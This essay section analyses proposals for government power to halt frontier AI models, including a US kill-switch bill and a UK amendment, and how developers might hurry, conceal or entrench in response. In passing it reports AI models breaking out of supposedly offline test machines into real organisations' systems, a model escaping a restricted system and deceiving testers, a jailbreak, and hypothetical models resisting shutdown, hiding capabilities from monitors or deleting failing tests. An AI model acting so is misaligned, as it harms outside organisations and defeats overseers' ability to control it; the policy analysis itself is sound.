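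*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) models when landowners gain by cutting timber early. An owner compares the cost of harvesting too soon with the expected loss from waiting, which is the value at stake multiplied by the probability of a restriction. That probability depends on the chance that woodpeckers arrive and the chance that officials detect them. Better detection therefore gives owners more reason to cut early, and better monitoring of AI developers could likewise give them more reason to act before they are restricted.

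Lueck and Michael tested this on 1,199 private forest plots in North Carolina, using surveys from 1984–85 and 1989–90. They estimate that an owner had a 44.1 percent chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand during that period if there were no woodpecker colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 percent chance if there were 171, the average in the area where the birds were most common. Owners in that area also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few colonies. Lueck and Michael think that a few owners made large changes while most made none. One owner, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80. Zhang also found, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut.

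Lueck and Michael roughly estimate that the forest that owners cut early could have housed 25 to 76 woodpecker colonies. But the Act also stopped owners from cutting forest where woodpeckers already lived, and Lueck and Michael could not tell which effect was larger. Evidence that some developers hurry would likewise not prove that a power to halt AI did more harm than good.

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a similar problem in climate policy, which he named the green paradox (Sinn, 2015). Owners of oil and coal who expect climate policy to shrink their future market have a reason to sell more now, which lowers today's prices and speeds up global warming. They sell earlier if they expect the policy's cost to them, adjusted for interest, to grow over time, and later if they expect it to shrink.

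Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested the theory on the Waxman-Markey bill, a US climate bill that never became law. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on whether the bill would pass, and the betting prices gave a daily estimate of its chances. When its chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 percent, and that merely debating it added about one day's worth of consumption. Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, estimates that the same debate may have added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions from coal.

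An AI developer gains from hurrying only if acting early lets it escape the restriction. A landowner who sells timber before a restriction takes effect keeps the money, but a company that hosts its own model has less to gain from an early release because the government can still order a halt afterward, as it did with Fable 5. The incentive to hurry is stronger for a developer that plans to publish its model's weights, or that can finish a training run before a limit on compute takes effect.

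Competition already pushes developers to release models quickly, so a fast release doesn't show that they feared a halt. Researchers could check whether developers brought releases forward after news that made restrictions more likely, much as Norman and Schlenker tracked oil prices. Until someone does, the idea that fear of a halt makes AI developers hurry remains a plausible but untested prediction.

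### Publishing less about dangers

Officials often depend on a company to tell them what its models can do. If reporting a dangerous ability might lead to a halt, the company has a reason to run fewer tests, describe the results vaguely or keep them private.

Concealment is much harder to measure than early timber cutting, because it leaves no record when it succeeds. Lueck and Michael knew of two cases in which Florida prosecuted landowners for deliberately killing woodpeckers, but could not say how many other killings had gone unnoticed.

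An incident at Anthropic shows how much can depend on a company's willingness to report. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic tested three Claude models on machines it believed were offline. The machines were connected to the internet, and the models got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest break-ins happened in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't find them until late July, when a competitor's disclosure prompted it to search its records. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

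Anthropic could probably have kept these break-ins quiet, at least for a while. Yet it reported them just weeks after the government restricted two of its models, which counts against the idea that the June order silenced the company. OpenAI also described more outside testing in its July report on GPT-5.6 than in its June one. But these are only two companies, and nobody outside them knows what they left out.

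A federal investigation has since given companies another reason to be careful about what they publish. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI. The investigation also covers METR, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026).

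Brinsa argues that the companies' own safety reports and incident records could become evidence against them. A company could respond by promising less, which would give the FTC less to compare with its conduct, or by making its reports more accurate, which would be a good result. Axios reports that the FTC demanded documents about recent safety incidents, and these could reveal whether the companies left anything important out of their public accounts.

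### Whether Anthropic's candour led to its halt

Some commentators think Anthropic brought the June order on itself by being open about what its models could do. In April 2026 it announced Mythos Preview, an earlier model of the same class as Fable 5, but withheld it from the public. Its report described deception, an escape from a restricted system, and abilities relevant to catastrophic biological weapons.

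The announcement alarmed governments. Gizmodo's *Class of AI Models Hyped as Scarily Powerful Apparently Scared the Government* cites a New York Times report that the Trump administration dropped its hands-off AI policy after the announcement, which also helped bring about the president's executive order on AI safety. Gizmodo says an overreaction to any flaw in Fable 5's safeguards is no surprise after such warnings.

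*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls* (Arel, 2026) compares the government's treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI. The government restricted only Anthropic's models, although Britain's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of a set of expert hacking tasks and Anthropic's Mythos 69 percent, a difference within the margin of error. If the two companies' models were about equally dangerous, Anthropic's louder warnings might explain the difference in treatment.

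The comparison is suggestive but weak. Arel describes the essay as low-confidence and had Claude, Anthropic's own model, research and write the passage about the test scores. Arel also acknowledges that Mythos may be better at analysing large codebases, which the scores might not capture. According to CyberScoop, the security experts who asked the government to lift the order wrote that AI had been finding flaws and producing working attacks at a superhuman level since the previous year. Their letter was about whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous, so it can't show why officials treated it that way.

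The immediate cause of the order also had little to do with Anthropic's candour. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, which they could have done even if Anthropic had never published a warning. The warnings may still have made officials take Amazon's call more seriously. The Pentagon's earlier dispute with Anthropic is another possible explanation for the company's treatment. OpenAI's publicity was less dramatic, yet two weeks later officials asked it to limit the release of its next model.

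Anthropic's warnings probably attracted official attention, but there is little evidence that the government would have left Fable 5 alone without them. Internal messages from before the order would be better evidence. The argument that the warnings led to the order would be much stronger if officials had cited Anthropic's April report in those messages as a reason to act, and weaker if they had discussed only Amazon's findings.

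Even if the argument is wrong, the case may make other developers more secretive. Rational Standard's *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* predicts that they will work in private, deal with the government as little as possible and publish nothing that officials could later use against them. They could point out that cooperation did not protect Anthropic. By Anthropic's account, the US government and other testers spent thousands of hours helping it examine Fable 5's safeguards before release, and the company said publicly at launch that some jailbreaks would remain possible.

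But publishing test results is different from advertising a model as frighteningly powerful. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) points to a tension in Anthropic's position. The company had said Mythos was too powerful to release, then argued after the order that other public models could do what the jailbreak had unlocked. Both statements could be true, since the jailbreak may have unlocked only a small part of what the model could do. Even so, a developer that wants to avoid Anthropic's trouble could publish the same results in plainer language rather than hide them.

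### Investing less or moving abroad

A threat can also discourage investment. In the 1990s, Chinese exporters paid low US tariffs under a temporary status. After the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989, Congress voted every year on whether to revoke it. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do so three times, but China never lost the status. In 2000, revocation would have raised the average tariff on Chinese exports from 4 percent to 31 percent. The threat ended after China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001.

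Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, measured how much this unused threat had held back trade. They compared thousands of products and found that exports grew faster between 2000 and 2005 where the threatened tariff increase had been larger. They accounted for changes in actual tariffs and transport costs, and checked that the result did not simply reflect growth in American demand or in Chinese exports to every country.

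Removing the threat raised Chinese exports to the United States by an estimated 38 percent, which was more than a third of the growth over those years. Exporters had behaved as if there was a 13 percent chance each year of losing the low tariffs. The threat had reduced exports about as much as an additional 5 percent tariff would have, which was more than the tariff exporters were paying.

The effect appeared only in industries where entering the American market required spending that exporters could not recover if they left. AI developers also make investments that are hard to recover, such as training a model, and so do customers who build products around one. A threat of sudden halts could make both hesitate. But an AI developer has more to lose by waiting than a typical exporter does, because its rivals may overtake it in the meantime.

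Arel predicts that American developers will slow down relative to Chinese ones because they don't know which models the government will let them release. The idea that developers will move abroad is also a prediction. Moving would be hard for a frontier developer, which needs enormous data centres and advanced chips whose export the United States controls.

Customers can protect themselves more easily. Two days after the June order, the law firm Mishcon de Reya advised companies to identify which of their activities depended on a single AI supplier and to prepare alternatives. The advice doesn't show how many companies followed it, and even those that did may not have needed a second supplier, because Anthropic's older models remained available throughout. Invoices or usage records from before and after the order could show whether customers spread their work across more suppliers.

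If they do, a later halt will do less damage, because they can switch to another model. False alarms would therefore be less harmful. Halts would also be easier to order, since fewer customers would complain.

Foreign governments have a reason to reduce their dependence too, because the order cut off users in allied countries without warning. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, predicts that they will build their own frontier models or turn to less restrictive partners. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund is very unlikely to be a result of the order, because the law firm Mishcon de Reya was already describing the fund two days later. New spending that a government explicitly linked to the order would be better evidence.

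More national models would make a worldwide halt harder to arrange, because more governments would have to agree to it. A country that carelessly used its power to halt AI could therefore make it harder for governments to act together against a serious danger later.

### Making a halt more costly

A developer can also make a halt less attractive to officials by publishing a model's weights, or by becoming so important to hospitals, banks or public agencies that a shutdown would cause serious disruption.

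In the earlier worked example, an official who took the cost of a halt to be 20 instead of 10 wrongly left the 15 systems in the middle group running. If developers got customers to depend on those systems so heavily that a halt really did cost 20, leaving them running would be the right decision, even though the systems would be no safer than before. Each halt would then lose 2 on average instead of gaining 8.

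This strategy is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. When Anthropic objected to the June order, it stressed that the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. This shows that developers can usefully cite a large customer base when arguing against a halt, but Anthropic would have wanted those customers anyway. Companies also publish weights to attract users or undercut competitors, so more open releases after June 2026 wouldn't by themselves show that developers feared a shutdown. Internal plans that listed protection from a halt as a reason for publishing would be much stronger evidence.

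Publishing weights is probably the most harmful of these reactions when a model is dangerous, because nobody can reverse it. A developer that delays an investment can make it later, and one that has kept a test result private can still report it.

### Whether developers can predict a halt

Developers are more likely to respond with caution if they can predict what will trigger a halt. In the earlier example, precautions costing $12 million cut the chance of a $100 million halt from 20 to 5 percent, for a total expected cost of $17 million. If publishing less cost $1 million and cut the chance to 17 percent, the total would be $18 million, so the developer would choose the precautions.

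If officials have never explained what they consider dangerous, the developer can't tell which precautions would satisfy them, so it expects the same $12 million to cut the chance only to 15 percent. The total would be $27 million, and publishing less would become the cheapest choice.

The June order left developers close to this second situation because, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* complained, it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Handley and Limão's results suggest that such uncertainty is harmful in itself. They attribute 71 percent of the tariff threat's effect on Chinese exports to uncertainty about future tariffs, and the rest to the prospect of higher tariffs on average.

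Clear rules can still provoke evasion if careful conduct makes a restriction more likely. The North Carolina landowners knew exactly what would trigger the Endangered Species Act, but an owner who kept the old pines that the woodpeckers needed ran a greater risk of losing the use of the land. A power to halt AI would create a similar problem if officials acted mainly on dangers that developers reported themselves, because the developers that tested most thoroughly would face the most halts.

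In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service began offering landowners Safe Harbor agreements. An owner who agreed to protect a base population of woodpeckers faced no further restrictions if more birds came. *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, a 2004 draft by Lueck and Michael, found little evidence of early cutting during the 1990s. Safe Harbor may have helped by giving owners more certainty, but officials had also proposed in 1992 to halve the area that owners had to protect for each colony, which may explain part of the result.

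Officials could make a comparable promise to AI developers that they can keep operating if they report any dangerous ability they find and take the precautions the promise sets out. Developers would then have less reason to hide such an ability, if they trusted officials to keep the promise.

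## Can the machinery be fast while the decision stays hard?

Governments could also prepare to carry out a halt quickly while making it hard to order one. With inspectors, technical controls and legal authority already in place, a halt could take effect within hours of an order. But whoever gave the order would still have to justify it to a court, a legislature or independent experts.

The US swine flu programme of 1976 shows why someone might separate preparing from deciding. In February a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists linked to the 1918 pandemic. In March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. No outbreak followed outside the base. By December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and officials stopped the programme because some of them had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

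Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government in 1978, criticised officials for not separating the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it. The government could have made the vaccine, which took months, and then waited for signs that the virus was spreading before using it. But waiting was risky, because flu might have crossed the country faster than officials could vaccinate people from a stockpile.

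### Three calls for a statute

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, days before the government restricted two of his company's models. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. Outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could "block or deter" the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only risks from those four dangers. The law would also have to protect companies from "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

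Under this plan, separate people produce the evidence and make the decision, so an official with a grudge would have to find support in a tester's report. This protection depends on the testers' independence. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises as testers, and officials could threaten to withdraw the authorisation of a tester whose findings they disliked.

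Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, wrote about the June order in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and called for "a technocratic law, passed by Congress and not by Executive fiat" that restrains the government as well as the industry. He compares it to drug regulation. The Food and Drug Administration can reject a drug only for reasons Congress has listed, and it must explain the rejection in writing and defend it if the company appeals. Ball wants similar limits on officials who regulate AI, though he doesn't want the same agency to do it.

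Ball also argues that elected politicians should decide the political question of how much catastrophic risk the country will tolerate, while specialists should decide the technical question of how serious a particular jailbreak is. He argues that in June officials judged the jailbreak themselves, with little time or technical knowledge and a prejudice against the company. He would leave such judgements to private bodies that compete under public supervision, an idea he takes from the scholar Gillian Hadfield. But if developers could choose among these bodies, they might choose the most lenient.

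Rozenshtein, the law professor who analysed the June order for Lawfare, called it "standardless". He argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set "meaningful standards and a defined process". A company needs a standard because officials could otherwise follow every procedural step and still halt a harmless model, and it needs a process to make them apply that standard.

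### How heavy the burden should be

In the earlier example, a biased official with ready capacity felt only a fifth of the harm a halt does to society. The official's threshold was 0.04, so all 100 alarms led to halts, for a total loss of 200. Now suppose the official must justify each halt in public and dislikes doing so as much as a loss of 10. The threshold rises to (2 + 2 + 10)/100, or 0.14. The official no longer orders halts on the 80 weak alarms, whose probability of 0.05 is now below the threshold, but still orders the other 20.

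How much this helps depends on how much of the burden falls on people other than the official. If the burden is only the official's reluctance to face awkward questions, the loss of 200 becomes a gain of 360, the best possible result in the example. If each justification also uses 10 units of staff time and legal fees, the gain is 160.

The same burden would make a careful official too cautious. An official who already weighs every downside would have a threshold of 0.22 and would ignore the 15 alarms in the middle group, so the gain would fall from 360 to 240 at best. A burden of 5 would suit both officials. Their thresholds would be 0.09 and 0.17, and each would order the same 20 halts. Any burden between 1 and 8 would work with these numbers, but a legislature can't measure how much an official dislikes a court hearing.

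A demand for evidence avoids part of this problem, because strong evidence makes a halt easier to justify, whereas paperwork that takes equally long in every case discourages both good and bad halts. Suppose the burden of justifying a halt were 10 for a weak alarm and 1 for any other. Both officials would then order the right 20 halts.

Review also takes time, and some of the harm may occur before it is finished. Each halt in the middle group averts an expected harm of 20 at a cost of 12. If 40 percent of that harm occurs during review, the halt averts only 12, which equals its cost. A halt on a strong alarm still breaks even after 80 percent of the harm has occurred. An AI system that was copying itself to outside computers might do that much damage within hours, while a model with a weak safeguard might do very little in a week.

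Legislators can avoid the delay by letting the official act first and face review afterwards. The prospect of review may still deter the official from issuing a weak order, but the company has to stay shut while it argues its case.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

Under the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, review would come after the order. At the end of November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the current term ends in January, after which its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

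The bill covers AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company that offers such a system to others falls under the bill if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

The revenue test could leave out the newest models. A model released in June earned nothing in the previous year, so the bill would not cover its developer if "such technology" means that particular model. If the phrase includes the company's earlier models, the bill would cover a large developer immediately. The department could settle the question by rule, and would need to, because people understand the dangers of new models least.

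Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts and patterns of use. They would report any "covered incident" within 15 days. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after determining that such an incident "has occurred". The secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent.

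The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. This could prevent a repeat of June, when the government restricted two whole models over one technique. A complete shutdown would be harder to defend if the secretary could block a single pattern of use. The bill also requires the department to consider milder steps when it writes its rules, such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

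A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would then have five days to reply, and silence would count as refusal, so a company could wait a week and receive no explanation. It would also have 60 days from the order to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, and the same court took months to rule on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

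The department could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. It would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either fine.

The U.S. House of Representatives text sets no end date for orders, doesn't require them to be renewed with fresh evidence and includes no conditions for lifting them. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill gives no deadline for the report and doesn't require its publication. It also exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. The exemption would protect trade secrets but make it harder for outsiders to check whether an order rested on good evidence.

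### Whether the June jailbreak would have qualified

The sponsors present their bill as a response to the June order. According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law", and the bill addresses the problems behind that case and the break-in at Hugging Face. But the jailbreak of Fable 5 doesn't fit well into any of the four kinds of incident the bill covers.

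| Covered incident | What the public record shows about the jailbreak |
|---|---|
| The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | Anthropic switched the model off without resistance |
| Unintended conduct by the model kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage | No reported deaths or damage |
| The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | People got round the safeguards, and the model concealed nothing |
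| The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | The model did what the researchers asked |

The secretary could try to stretch the last category. It includes a model that behaves contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", and Anthropic did not want Fable 5 to help with hacking. But the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model. Based on the public facts, the June halt would probably not have qualified.

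The break-in at Hugging Face may not qualify either, because it began during an internal OpenAI test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the new power. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment by the time they attacked Hugging Face. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and one of the models involved was not yet available to customers.

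The bill may miss both of the events that prompted it, but it could also cover trivial ones, because only the category for deaths and damage sets a minimum level of harm. For example, if a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault and the agent deletes the test that detects it, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended, which could count as a loss of control. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against an excessive order. A narrower definition would set a minimum level of actual or likely harm for every category.

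### Older powers would remain

The AI Kill Switch Act would amend the Homeland Security Act but not export-control law. So even if the Secretary of Homeland Security found no covered incident, the Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one it sent in June.

The new law might still have some indirect effect. Once Congress had set conditions for shutting down a model, a company could argue in court that officials must not avoid those conditions by stretching an export law. Judges might accept this argument, but the company would have to survive the halt until they ruled.

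Congress could remove the doubt by making the new statute the only way to halt a model within the United States on safety grounds. This would be hard to draft because export controls also have legitimate uses, such as stopping a company from sending a model's weights to a foreign army. Attaching the same duties to every power would be simpler. The Commerce Department could still send its letters, but any letter that took a model away from American users would need published reasons and a prompt hearing.

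### Britain's proposed last-resort power

Labour MP Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) proposed letting British ministers order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that it runs. The power would apply to data centres rather than developers. Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members supported the amendment. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the group's work with Sobel on it.

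A minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks. The failure would also have to create a catastrophic risk, such as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The minister could therefore act before the catastrophe happened, whereas the deaths-and-damage category in the American bill applies only after the harm has occurred. The amendment also covers people who deliberately use AI for an attack. Both features make the amendment more useful in an emergency but leave more to the minister's judgement.

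The proposal describes the enforcement machinery in more detail than the American bill does. Data-centre operators would install the equipment needed to obey an order, maintain secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises would make a halt faster without making it easier to justify. They could reveal in advance, for example, that an order reaches the wrong person or that switching off one system also disables a hospital's records.

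Within seven days of an order, the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. This duty is firmer than the one in the American bill, which requires a report but sets no deadline for it. Still, the order could continue without Parliament's approval, and the amendment sets no expiry date. Before a data centre could resume operations, its operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. That gives the operator a way to end the halt, as long as officials say clearly which steps are enough.

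The amendment provides for an application to the High Court when officials use enforcement powers against someone they suspect of breaking the rules, and the court could cancel the measures or order compensation. That right doesn't cover the original shutdown order, so an operator that obeyed at once might have to rely on the ordinary procedure for challenging ministers' decisions. Computer Weekly reported that operators would receive as much notice of a shutdown as possible, but the amendment only requires officials to explain enforcement action they have already taken.

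Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the amendment among those before the House of Commons on 16 June. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (Lloyd, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's view that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off".

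Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reports the government's main objection, that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a good reason not to use the power against a model that runs abroad, but a much weaker one when a system attacking British hospitals runs in a British data centre, where an order could stop it.

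The government has instead concentrated on information and staff. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in October that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that the AI Security Institute was testing the newest models (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The government was also considering how companies could report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government then tabled its own amendment on investigating AI security incidents. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause that would give officials very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

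These measures would help officials recognise a danger but would not give ministers the authority to stop it. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that the bill was still before Parliament in mid-November, with a major vote due on the 24th.

### Making a halt harder to renew

Neither the American bill nor the British amendment makes a halt harder to continue as time passes. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a rule that would do this for emergency powers after terrorist attacks. The president could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 percent of the votes, the two after that 70 percent, and any further extension 80 percent.

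A renewal rule keeps the first decision quick and puts most of the burden on long emergencies. In the worked example, two halts became entrenched, and their losses of 200 each turned an overall gain of 360 into a loss of 20. If a renewal rule had ended both halts with losses of 30 each, the overall gain would have been 320.

The rule could also end a halt too early. Once an extension needs 80 percent, a developer has to persuade only a little over a fifth of legislators to let a dangerous model run again. Legislators also can't debate every order against a single company, so Ackerman's rule suits an industry-wide pause better. For one model, a court could demand stronger evidence at each renewal. The order would then become harder to renew if the government had only a suspicion, but much less so if it could show the fault was still there.

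### Why neither side is satisfied

Critics of ready capacity can object that safeguards fail against a determined executive. President Trump's executive order of 2 June expressly ruled out a licensing requirement for new models, and ten days later his administration required Anthropic to get a licence. Ball concludes that developers now need the government's approval in practice, whatever the official policy. He proposes a statute, which courts can enforce and a president can't revoke alone. But a statute already set procedures for the Pentagon when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and officials wrote their justification after Hegseth had announced the decision.

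The AI Kill Switch Act would be open to the same abuse. One secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and consider the company's first appeal. If that secretary expected no court ruling for several months and no personal consequences, the burden might be worth less than 1 in the worked example, and all 80 weak halts would go ahead. An independent finding before the order, as Amodei proposes, would be harder to fake but take longer.

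Supporters of ready capacity fear that delay. They can also object that the American bill requires the wrong kind of evidence. Before a disaster, the best warning will often come from a test, yet the bill doesn't count dangerous behaviour during structured testing as an incident. A company could see its model try to disable a monitor in the laboratory, and the secretary would have no power to act until something similar happened outside the laboratory.

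Detection may cause longer delays than the legal procedure. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, calls detection "the real bottleneck". He supports the bill in principle but warns that nobody has settled who would decide, how quickly they would have to do so, or what would happen if a false alarm shut down an essential service. He also expects attackers to try to steal the switch or fake an order. Checking that an order is genuine also takes time, though drills could reduce this to minutes.

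Legislators could partly meet both objections by requiring more justification for a longer halt. A secretary might stop a model for three days on a signed statement of the evidence, including test results, but need an independent finding to extend the halt. Three days would be enough for a basic technical check and would limit the damage from a false alarm. Officials could try to evade the limit by renewing the order whenever it lapsed, so the law would also have to forbid a second order based on the same evidence.
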